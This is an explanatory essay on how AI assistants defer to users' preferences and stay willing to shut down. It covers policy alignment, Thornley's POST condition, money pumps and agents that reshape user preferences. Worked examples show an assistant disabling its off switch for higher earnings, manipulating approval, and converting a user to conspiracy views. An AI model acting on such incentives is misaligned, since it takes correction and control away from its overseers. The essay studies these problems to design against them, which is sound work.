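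Caution and doubts about updating matter less in the basic game. If the user never errs and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting and trading both yield 10 when the trade is good, but when it is bad, waiting yields 0 and trading yields −10. Waiting is never worse, so even a very cautious agent that is bad at updating should prefer it. These problems arise when the answer may mislead or when the agent decides for itself what to do with the answer, and most real assistants face both conditions.

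### Preferences that depend on beliefs

The lotteries in a deference rule have stated probabilities, but most real actions don't. A user who refuses a trade may dislike its likely results or may be wrong about what those results are.

Choices alone may not reveal whether a person's beliefs or values explain a decision. Suppose the user turns down a fund because it would do badly in a crash. They might think a crash has a probability of 10 per cent and that they would lose 10 units of utility in one, or that it has a probability of 25 per cent and they would lose 4. Either way, the expected loss is 1. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker showed more generally that probabilities and utilities can be changed together without changing any of a person's decisions. Abram Demski's forum post *Policy Alignment* (2018) applies this result to agents that learn from people. Questions about lotteries with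 agreed odds would separate the two, but an assistant that only watches its user can't ask them.

Developers can therefore aim for two kinds of deference. A value-learning agent works out the human's utility function and maximises it using its own beliefs. Demski proposes an agent that instead does what the human would want it to do, judged by the human's beliefs as well as their values. He first called this policy approval and later policy alignment. For each action, the agent estimates the human's expected utility, supposing that the agent takes that action when it has its current evidence.

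Suppose a plan will be worth either +10 or −10 to the users. The agent thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of going well, the users think the chance is 20 per cent, and there is no time to discuss it. The plan's expected value is 8 under the agent's beliefs and −6 under the users' beliefs. The value-learning agent carries out the plan although every user prefers that it didn't, while the policy-aligned agent does not carry it out.

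One commenter on the post objects that an assistant that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if it can't explain how it knows. Demski replies that this depends on whether the user trusts the assistant on such matters. A user who thinks the assistant is usually right when it claims to know the numbers will want it to buy tickets, and the policy-aligned assistant will buy them, but a user who thinks it is deluded has no reason to want this.

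The user may not need to trust the assistant much. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million. A user who cares only about average winnings should want the assistant to buy the ticket if its claims to know the numbers are right more than once in 500,000 times. The same user wouldn't buy a ticket themselves, because they don't know the numbers. Deferring to people's preferences about what the agent should do in a given situation is therefore less restrictive than doing what they would do themselves.

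Another commenter argues that if people are confused about what to believe, they may want the agent to use its greater intelligence to find the right probabilities. Demski accepts that people's beliefs are probably incoherent, so a policy-aligned agent must decide which beliefs to count as mistakes, just as a value-learning agent must do for desires. The policy-aligned agent also needs its own beliefs about what people want and believe, and these may be wrong. He claims only that it is less likely to carry out a plan it knows people oppose. A third participant would let the agent use its own beliefs but have it ask for clarification whenever the result differs too much from what people would approve.

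This compromise is attractive when there is time to talk. If the agent can show the users its evidence, and they come to prefer the plan, the two kinds of deference agree. When the users can't check the evidence, the agent's better information is a good reason to overrule their preferences only if they have an independent reason to trust the agent. Its confidence is not enough, because a badly mistaken agent may be just as confident.

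One commenter notes that if the agent may keep explaining its plan until people approve, it can manipulate the approval it defers to.

### Learning from instructions and from choices

An agent that asked about every decision would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, so users have to communicate their preferences in advance. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested two ways of doing this, through example choices and through written instructions. American adults recruited online each chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to judge the agents.

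The agents were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One received a participant's 13 earlier choices, and the other the participant's written instructions. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267. The agent with the choices predicted 74 per cent of the new choices correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the agent with the instructions.

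| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between choices and instructions is statistically significant but small. Ellis and Huang attribute most of it to people's difficulty describing what they want, since instructions written by Claude did about as well as the choices. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and often used words such as "highest" and "chance". Claude's averaged 1,546 characters and referred to expected value much more often. Two choices from the harder questions were as useful as a person's instructions.

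Even the better agent was wrong about a quarter of the time, so it would often break a deference rule that covered every pair. A standard expected-utility model, which Ellis and Huang fitted to each person's 13 choices, also predicted 75 per cent, so Claude probably didn't misread the evidence. Some of the errors probably occurred because people are inconsistent, as the students in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment were.

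Six of the 13 questions in each set tested for choices like Allais's. For example, many people prefer a sure prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The probabilities in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so no expected-utility agent can have both preferences. Ellis and Huang counted the reversals of this kind, in either direction, in each person's first set of choices. A quarter of the participants had none, and 23 per cent had three or the maximum of four.

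Both agents were less accurate at predicting people with more reversals. Each reversal lowered accuracy by about 4.1 percentage points for the agent with written instructions and 2.6 for the agent with the choices. The two agents did about equally well for people with no reversals, but for people with four, the estimates imply accuracy of about 61 per cent with instructions and 68 per cent with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more to explain, because they would have to describe how they weigh probabilities as well as how much they value money, whereas their choices reflect both.

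The participants also had to pick which of the two agents would choose for them. When one agent was more accurate, only 56 per cent picked it, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Letting users decide how to communicate their preferences therefore doesn't ensure that they pick the method that works best for them.

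Ellis and Huang found similar results when they repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when a person's choices and instructions conflicted, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions. So even with the same person and the same information, what the agent does can depend on which model the developer uses.

### Compliance and alignment

An assistant that often differs from its user may have misunderstood them, or it may be following preferences of its own. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) proposes a way to detect such preferences from choices. In his Luce alignment model, the agent follows the user's preferences with probability α and its own otherwise. He calls α the agent's compliance and uses "alignment" for the similarity between the agent's preferences and the user's.

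The user and the agent both choose at random, according to a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option has a positive number, and the probability of choosing it is its number divided by the total for all the options on the list. If u gives the user's numbers and v the agent's own, the probability that the agent picks x from a list S is:

ρ(x, S) = α · u(x) / Σu(y) + (1 − α) · v(x) / Σv(y)

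The sums cover every option y on the list. A fully aligned agent and a fully compliant one both choose each option with the same probability as the user. But if compliance falls slightly, the aligned agent's choices stay the same, while a compliant agent whose preferences are very different from the user's may start to do serious harm.

Partial compliance can show up in an assistant's choices as a violation of Luce's rule, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the user's numbers are 3 for the bond, 1 for the fund and 1 for the casino chip, while the assistant's own are 1, 1 and 3, and the assistant follows the user half the time. Given only the bond and the fund, the user would pick the bond 75 per cent of the time and the assistant by itself would pick it 50 per cent of the time. Combined, that makes 62.5 per cent, or odds of 5 to 3 for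 the bond over the fund. If we add the chip, the assistant picks the bond 40 per cent of the time, the fund 20 per cent and the chip 40 per cent, so the odds of the bond over the fund rise to 2 to 1.

The odds change because the assistant picks the chip mostly when it is following its own preferences. When it still picks the bond or the fund, it is more likely to be following the user. Suleymanov proves that the odds shift in this way for some lists unless the agent is fully aligned, fully compliant or completely autonomous.

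If an analyst can also observe the user's choices, these shifts reveal the exact level of compliance and both sets of numbers, apart from their scale. If the analyst sees only the agent's choices, and there are at least four options, the two sets of preferences can almost always still be recovered, but the data don't show which set is the user's. An agent that follows the user 70 per cent of the time makes the same choices as one that follows the user 30 per cent of the time with the two sets of preferences swapped. To tell them apart, the analyst has to assume either that the agent follows the user more than half the time or that it does so less than half the time.

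The method also relies on the user choosing by Luce's rule. The earlier user violated this rule by picking the bond over the fund, then picking the fund once a riskier investment made it look moderate. An assistant that copied this user perfectly would also change its odds of choosing the fund over the bond depending on what else was on the list. An analyst who saw only the assistant's choices could mistake the user's inconsistency for the assistant's own hidden preference.

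Researchers can also test a language model's choices when it isn't acting for anyone. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models the same kinds of gambles that Tversky gave his students. Each model chose between every pair of gambles in five sets, with the odds and prizes written in six different ways, for a total of 60,000 choices.

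Song and colleagues applied both Tversky's test for cycles in majority choices and the stricter test that Regenwetter and colleagues used. Of the 600 results, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, seven of them from one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question used percentages and dollar signs, so the wording of a question can affect a model's consistency as well as a person's.

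These models are far weaker than the best of 2026, and the researchers made them answer without any reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about current assistants. The results also don't show whom a model would obey.

### When humans defer to the agent

A deference rule assumes that human preferences come first and the agent's follow from them. Suppose instead that a user trusts the assistant so much that they prefer whichever investment it prefers. Whether the assistant prefers the bond or the fund, the user will share its preference, and the assistant will obey the rule. Any preferences the assistant might have would satisfy both the one-way rule and the copying rule, so the developer can't use either rule to decide what to build.

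If the user distrusts the assistant and always prefers the opposite of what it prefers, no strict preference satisfies the rule. If the assistant prefers the bond, the user prefers the fund, so the assistant must switch to the fund, but then the user switches to the bond. The assistant can follow the rule only by having no preference, and only if the user then has none either.

Partial trust can lead to a definite answer. Let a be the strength of the assistant's preference for the bond over the fund. Suppose the user's own judgement favours the bond by 2, and they add half of the assistant's strength of preference, so their preference has strength 2 + 0.5a. If the assistant copies this, then a = 2 + 0.5a, and the only solution is a = 4. This is twice as strong as the user's own judgement, because each treats the other's agreement as further support. If the user instead added all of the assistant's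 strength, the equation would be a = 2 + a, which has no solution. If they also had no judgement of their own, it would be a = a, which every number satisfies.

Something similar could happen to Demski's policy-aligned agent. If people trust an algorithm's beliefs more than their own, he would let the agent use that algorithm. But if the algorithm they trust most is the agent itself, their approval no longer provides an independent check.

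The off-switch game has the same weakness. A user who approves every trade the assistant proposes gives it no information, so waiting is worth 2, the same as trading at once, and the assistant has no reason to keep its off switch. A developer could partly avoid this problem by having the assistant ask for the user's opinion before giving its own, but this works only if the user has formed an opinion without the assistant's help.

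### Agents that change what people want

An agent can also change people's preferences without having their trust. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a model in which each action affects both the world and the person's preferences. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob doesn't want to see them, even if he came to believe them. If he does come to believe them, he will always want to see them, even if he stopped believing.

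If the rule refers to the preferences Bob has after the system acts, it permits both converting him and leaving him alone, because either way he will prefer what the system did. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the rule permits neither of the assistant's options. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. If the assistant encourages him to write, he will wish it hadn't, and if it doesn't, he will wish it had.

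The rule must therefore say whose preferences count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | Prevents the person from changing their mind |
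| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the agent | Can't help the person to improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, but the agent must not alter how they develop | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic | Those of the moment, ignoring later effects | Allows influence that pays off immediately |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
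| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | May permit nothing except inaction |

The real-time objective asks the agent to satisfy people as they are at each moment, which gives the system a reason to convert Bob. He rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but once he believes in the conspiracy, he rates each further video at +100. After three videos the total is +100, so a system that plans at least that far ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, when people can change once and not change back, an agent that plans far enough ahead will change them if it could keep them more satisfied on average after the change than before it. They argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to pursuing the real-time objective.

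Shorter planning doesn't always help. A system that considers only the next click will show people misleading headlines, because it ignores the trust it will lose later. YouTube began to explore longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait.

An agent that serves people's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change what they want later, although fixing the preferences at the start seems to remove it. Such an agent would protect Bob if he started out wanting to avoid conspiracy theories. But if he already believed in them, it would keep showing them to him, and if he stopped believing on his own, it would try to convince him again. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage a patient's existing unhealthy habits of thought. Serving initial preferences can also cause the agent to change people. An assistant that serves Derek's initial ambition will make him a poet and keep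 him one, even though he will hate it by then.

The mathematics doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers as in Bob's example could describe a case where the influence seems desirable. A person who dislikes classical music might come to love it after a few lessons and be glad that the teacher persisted. To treat the two cases differently, a deference rule would need information about how a preference came about, which a list of preferences between lotteries doesn't include. Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used Carroll and colleagues' model to ask again which preferences an AI system should serve when they change.

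The ParetoUD objective is meant to avoid the question by applying a unanimity rule to all the versions of a person that the agent could bring about. By each version's preferences, the agent's plan must be at least as good as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the agent picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This allows some influence, such as teaching that people would welcome both before and after it.

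But in Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes the test, because his two versions disagree about everything else the system could do. Developers also have to decide what counts as doing nothing, which is hard for a service that people already use every day. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

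## What the agent does where the rule is silent

When a user has a preferential gap, the assistant has no preference to follow, but it still has to put the savings somewhere. Unanimity rules create more such cases because they drop every preference that fails in some comparison.

The earlier user has no preference between the bond and the fund when the fund's chance of doing well is 60 per cent. A third option is the same bond with a $20 fee. The user prefers the bond without the fee, but the fee is too small to give the user a preference between the fund and the bond with the fee.

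As with the ice-cream flavours, this lack of preference must be a gap rather than indifference. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly when arguments from small changes like the $20 fee reveal incomplete preferences, and concludes that they need not threaten the possibility of rational choice.

### Choice rules for incomplete preferences

The usual rule, to pick an option at least as good as all the others, fails here because no option qualifies. A weaker rule, maximality, allows any option unless the user prefers another to it. It excludes the bond with the fee and allows the free bond and the fund. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) proposes a variant, Strong Maximality, and shows that it always allows at least one option if and only if the preferences meet Suzumura's condition, which also determines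 whether a ranking can extend them.

Maximality can allow poor choices. The gap in the user's preferences came from two utility functions. They assign the bond 0.5 and 0.7, and both assign the fund 0.6. Suppose a broker offers to toss a coin between the bond and the fund, for a fee worth 0.02. The two functions assign this offer 0.53 and 0.63. The user doesn't prefer the bond to the offer, because the bond is worse under the first function, and doesn't prefer the fund to the offer, because the fund is worse under the second. Maximality therefore lets the assistant pay the broker, unless a free coin toss is also among the options. Benavoli and colleagues describe a stricter rule, which excludes the broker's offer by allowing only options that are best under at least one of the utility functions.

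Both rules still leave the bond and the fund as options. The assistant can toss its own coin, keep whatever it already holds, or ask the user. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) proposes another rule, which picks an option only if nothing on the list beats it and it beats something else on the list.

| Rule | Bond or fund | Bond, bond with fee, or fund |
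|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Allows either | Allows the bond or the fund |
| Choose at random | Bond or fund, by chance | Bond or fund, by chance |
| Keep the current option | Whichever it holds | The same, but it swaps the bond with the fee for the free bond |
| Gerasimou's rule | Picks neither | Picks the bond |
| Ask | The user decides | The user decides between the bond and the fund |

Gerasimou's rule describes how people behave. They put off hard choices, and they often choose an option more readily when a slightly worse version appears beside it. The second habit would be a weakness in an assistant, because a broker could sell the bond just by listing a worse one.

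Choosing at random fits Thornley's behavioural definition of a lack of preference. It does little harm when the user can barely tell the options apart. But a user can also lack a preference because things they care about a great deal conflict, as in a choice between two careers, and few people would want to make that choice at random.

Keeping the current option makes the assistant predictable, though Thornley notes that some sets of options have no obvious current one. New savings, for example, haven't been invested yet. The rule can also make the assistant miss gains. Suppose the assistant holds the bond with the fee, and a broker offers to exchange it for the fund and would then exchange the fund for the fee-free bond. The assistant refuses the first exchange because the user doesn't prefer the fund to the bond with the fee, so it never gets the fee-free bond.

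Asking works only if the user can answer. A user with a real gap in their preferences may say "I can't compare them", and an assistant that refuses to accept this answer will learn something false about those preferences.

### What a forced answer teaches the assistant

Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game so that the robot has to learn what the human wants. The human first reports some of her preferences. The robot uses these to estimate her utility function and looks for an improvement on what she would otherwise do. It can then make the change at once, do nothing, or let her decide.

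With a single utility function, the results resemble those of the original game. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of her utilities never lets her decide. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never let the human decide, while robots that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes did.

They then give the human two utility functions and force her to choose. She resolves the conflict by averaging the functions, with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose the savings user gives the first function a weight of 40 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The user picks the bond whenever that weight is below 50 per cent, which happens about 84 per cent of the time, and the fund otherwise. The user always picks the free bond over the bond with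 the fee, because the free bond scores higher on both functions.

A robot that assumes a single utility function will use the average one, which gives the bond 0.62 and the fund 0.6. It will treat the other 16 per cent of the user's answers as errors. If it is certain of its estimate, it will buy the bond without asking, since asking could only lead to a mistake. Yet the format of the question produced those 16 per cent of answers, not any mistake by the user.

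This is a good argument against forced comparisons, but a weaker one for the claim that safety requires incomplete preferences. The conclusion that the robot always evades supervision holds only if the robot has no uncertainty. An uncertain robot may still let the human decide, even if it mistakes the gaps in her preferences for noise.

The proposed remedy lets people say that they can't compare two options, and gives each option a list of numbers, one for each utility function. The bond gets (0.5, 0.7) and the fund (0.6, 0.6). One action dominates another only if it is better according to every function. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, no action dominates letting her decide.

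An agent with gaps in its preferences won't necessarily let the user decide. Suppose the user holds the bond and the assistant is considering buying the fund. If it waits, the user will keep the bond, because the fund isn't better on both counts, so waiting is worth (0.5, 0.7). Buying the fund at once is worth (0.6, 0.6), so neither option dominates the other. The robot in the paper takes no action when it can't compare its options, which amounts to keeping the current one. An assistant that chose at random among undominated actions would sometimes buy the fund without asking, so its safety depends on its choice rule as well as on the gaps in its preferences.

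### Considerations that outrank any amount of another

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that a safe agent needs non-Archimedean utilities. On an ordinary, Archimedean scale, enough small gains always outweigh a large loss. Suppose the assistant gets 100 for obeying an instruction to shut down and 10 for each trade it completes. If the instruction comes with 11 trades left, ignoring it earns 110, which is more than the 100 for obeying. Raising the reward for obeying to 1,000 fails in the same way once 101 trades are left. An infinite reward fixes this, but it makes every obedient action worth infinity, so the assistant can't tell a good trade from a bad one.

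The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which scores each action with two numbers in a fixed order. The first records whether the action complies with the latest shutdown instruction, and the second measures how well it does the task. The assistant compares the second numbers only when the first are equal, so no amount of trading can outweigh the instruction, but the assistant can still rank trades.

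The first number has to depend on what the user has said. An assistant that always scored being off higher than being on would try to cause its own shutdown, and one that always scored being on higher would try to prevent it. This dependence is hard to learn from examples. If the training data leave out the user's instructions, the assistant will learn to prefer whichever state was preferred more often in the examples. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building in the first number and learning only the second.

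Strict priorities work poorly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an overriding rule against killing might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is an easier case, since the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as they do for a pilot taking over from an autopilot.

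No instruction is certain to get through. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that an agent that values some outcomes infinitely more than others will pay a fixed sum to remove even the smallest risk of the worse ones. An assistant that gave compliance this kind of priority would spend all the user's savings to reduce the chance of missing a shutdown instruction from one in a trillion to zero. Almost any user would prefer to keep the savings, so spending them to ensure compliance would break the one-way rule.

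### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley tries to secure shutdown with gaps instead of priorities. If an agent were merely indifferent between a shorter and a longer run, any small improvement to the longer one could lead it to resist shutdown, whereas a gap can survive the improvement. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to meet a condition he calls POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is roughly the whole life of the agent, and the condition has two parts:

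- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

POST and some further conditions together imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. Suppose the assistant earns the user $100 a day, and disabling its off switch would cost $50 on the first day. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 90 per cent chance of running for one day and a 10 per cent chance of running for two. Disabling the switch reverses these chances.

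| Action | If it runs one day | If it runs two days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch | $100 | $200 | $110 |
| Disable the switch | $50 | $150 | $140 |

An agent that maximises average earnings will disable the switch. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length, finds that leaving the switch alone is better for both lengths, and leaves it alone. The agent can still choose despite the gaps in its preferences, because nearly every action available to it leaves some chance of each length, and it can rank such actions.

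Thornley gives the same reason for choosing this condition over deference as he gives for not relying on Full Alignment: simple conditions are easier to train than complex human preferences. Even an agent that merely avoids resisting shutdown has to know a lot about those preferences, because delaying shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance but delaying it by satisfying the user doesn't, and the difference depends on what people want. POST requires only that the agent choose by chance between runs of different lengths, whatever else it wants, so it would restrain even an agent that cared only about paperclips.

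In training, the agent gets a lower reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate and does best by choosing at random. Thornley and his co-authors found that this worked well for simple reinforcement-learning agents, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about large language models. It is also harder to say when a run ends if the agent copies itself or hands its work to other programs.

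POST conflicts with a deference rule that covers every pair of lotteries. If the user prefers the assistant off overnight, the one-way rule requires the assistant to prefer a shorter run, which POST forbids. A developer who wants both can limit deference to runs of the same length. The user's preferences then determine how the assistant does its work. If training goes wrong and the assistant learns to want something else, POST still gives it no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thornley therefore presents POST as a third line of defence, behind deference and a trained aversion to resisting shutdown.

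The combination has drawbacks. The assistant won't spend a dollar on repairing a failing power supply if the only benefit is a longer run, even if the user would want the repair. It may also delay its own shutdown as a side effect of doing its job. Suppose it persuades a government to pay a stipend to everyone who uses a savings assistant. POST permits this because the stipend makes the user richer however long the assistant runs, but the stipend also gives the user a reason never to switch the assistant off.

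### The money pump for gaps

Gaps can also cost money. Suppose the assistant holds the free bond, and a broker offers to swap it for the fund and then to swap the fund for the bond with the $20 fee. The user has no preference against either swap. An assistant that tosses a coin at each offer will make both swaps a quarter of the time, and end up with a $20 fee on a bond it could have kept for free.

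Unlike the pump for cycles, this one doesn't force the agent to trade, since it can refuse either swap without going against a preference. *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that the agent should refuse the first swap as a precaution, because accepting could lead to something worse than the bond and can't lead to anything it prefers. Gustafsson then constructs a pump that exploits this precaution. The assistant again holds the free bond and hears up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealings:

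1. Pay $20 and keep the bond.
2. Pay $40 and keep the bond.
3. Swap the bond for the fund.
4. Swap the bond for the fund and pay $20.

At the fourth offer the assistant has no preference, so it might accept. This means that if it refuses the third offer, it might end up paying $20 for the fund, and it can't get anything it prefers to the fund, so it would accept the third. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between paying $40 for the bond and taking the fund. The assistant has no preference here either, so it might pay the $40. If it refuses the first offer, it might end up paying that $40, and it can't get anything it prefers to paying $20, so it accepts the first offer and pays $20 for a bond it could have kept for free.

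Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the agent needs only a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping the free bond for the fund, the assistant won't accept the bond with the fee. In the longer pump, once it has refused the fund when it was free, it won't pay $20 for it. It can therefore refuse all four offers and be sure of keeping the bond.

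This policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it reasons backwards from the last choice. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than A. The policy could make it act against a preference only by forbidding B for being worse than A and leaving C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so the agent wouldn't have turned A down.

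The policy is a mild form of resolute choice, McClennen's approach of making a plan and sticking to it. It is mild because an agent with gaps in its preferences uses its plan only to choose between options when it prefers neither, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences has to go against a preference to keep to its plan.

Gustafsson objects that even this is hard to justify. By the time the assistant hears the fourth offer, it can no longer get the fund for nothing, and a lost opportunity is no reason to refuse something it doesn't disprefer. Thornley replies that for someone building an agent, it matters little whether sticking to a plan is rational in this sense, as long as the agent can do it. This seems right for an assistant, because the user wants to keep the $20, and a developer who can train the assistant to remember what it has refused doesn't need to show that the memory gives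 it a reason to refuse the fourth offer.

Another problem arises when an agent with gaps in its preferences faces uncertain options. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two accounts gets the bond and which gets the fund, and the bank adds $20 to the first account either way. However the coin lands, the user has no preference between the two accounts' contents. But before the toss, the first account is better, because both accounts offer an even chance of the bond or the fund and the first also has the $20. An agent that satisfies transitivity and independence must prefer the first account.

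That preference violates what *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) calls the Never Worse Principle, which says you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. The paper argues that any plausible theory for agents with gaps that keeps this principle will violate transitivity, and that the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the one against gaps. A deference rule about lotteries avoids intransitivity by giving up the principle. I would take the account with the extra $20, as I expect most savers would.

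### Whether sticking to plans fills the gaps

Thornley's policy saves the assistant money by letting its earlier choices restrict its later ones. After swapping the free bond for the fund, it always refuses the bond with the fee, as if it preferred the fund. Critics in the forum debate over the proposal worried that an agent's preference gaps would close one by one in this way, which they called trammelling. An agent that began with no preference about when it shuts down might then acquire one.

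Defenders reply that the plan only breaks ties. If the same assistant is given a choice between the fund and the bond with the fee, with no earlier choices behind it, it will still choose at random. One critic answered that any single series of choices could also have come from an agent with complete preferences. That is true, but the two agents behave differently over many separate choices, which matters for shutdown. An agent with gaps in its preferences can refuse to give anything up for a longer run, and still refuse after that run is slightly improved.

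A stronger version of the worry concerns agents that don't know which offers are coming. Suppose an assistant that keeps its current option often holds the bond with the fee, and that brokers who offer it the fund in exchange sometimes then offer the free bond for the fund. If the assistant always accepted the fund, it would sometimes end up with the free bond and otherwise with the fund, which the user likes no less than the bond with the fee. A developer, or the training process itself, might therefore make the assistant accept every time. On the behavioural definition, it would then have a preference where it used to have a gap.

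Defenders answer that an agent able to estimate the chance of a later offer can treat the first swap as a lottery and choose accordingly, while keeping the gaps in its preferences. An agent that can't estimate this chance will never notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change. The developer could close the gaps, but can also decide not to. The main danger is therefore the training process, which may reward closing gaps without anyone deciding that it should.

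The agent may remain safe even if some gaps in its preferences close. Filling a gap adds a preference without reversing an existing one. The assistant that could disable its off switch already prefers to leave it alone, because disabling it costs $50 however long the run lasts. This protection depends on resistance always using some resources, and on the agent continuing to compare its actions separately for each run length.

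*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a formal rule for choosing over time and derives conditions meant to ensure that an agent with gaps in its preferences avoids foreseeable losses and stays willing to shut down. The paper distinguishes two standards. An agent meets the lower one if nobody can force it into a sure loss, and the higher one if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The assistant that tosses a coin at each swap meets only the lower standard.

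None of this gives an agent a reason to protect the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers the bond to the fund has a reason to resist losing that preference, since it would later buy what it now considers the wrong one. An agent with no preference between them lacks this reason, because acquiring a preference will only lead it to choose something it doesn't now disprefer. Developers may therefore have to train the agent to keep its gaps, or check periodically that they remain.

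### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would say that the assistant's trouble with the bond and the fund began when the developer reduced the user's values to preferences. The user may be torn between security and growth. Two utility functions represent that conflict but leave out the reasons behind it.

Suppose two users have the same gap, but one needs the money for a house next year and the other is saving for retirement in thirty years. A deference rule treats them alike because they have the same preferences between lotteries. A good financial adviser would ask what the money was for, and would probably steer the first user towards the bond. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose role-based standards of this kind, and want the people affected to negotiate them.

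The standards of a good adviser can guide the assistant where the user's preferences don't settle the choice. None of the choice rules gives substantial guidance there. But Thornley's objection applies to these standards in a stronger form, because they are at least as complex as one user's preferences, and a developer can't test whether the assistant meets them by offering it pairs of lotteries. Advisers also disagree with one another, so the standards will have gaps too.

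The two approaches can still support each other. Thornley credits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with suggesting that conditions like POST could apply wherever an agent should have preferences within a context but none between contexts. For example, a savings assistant could have preferences about how to invest the user's savings but none about how much the user saves. It would then have no reason to talk the user out of a holiday so that it had more to invest.
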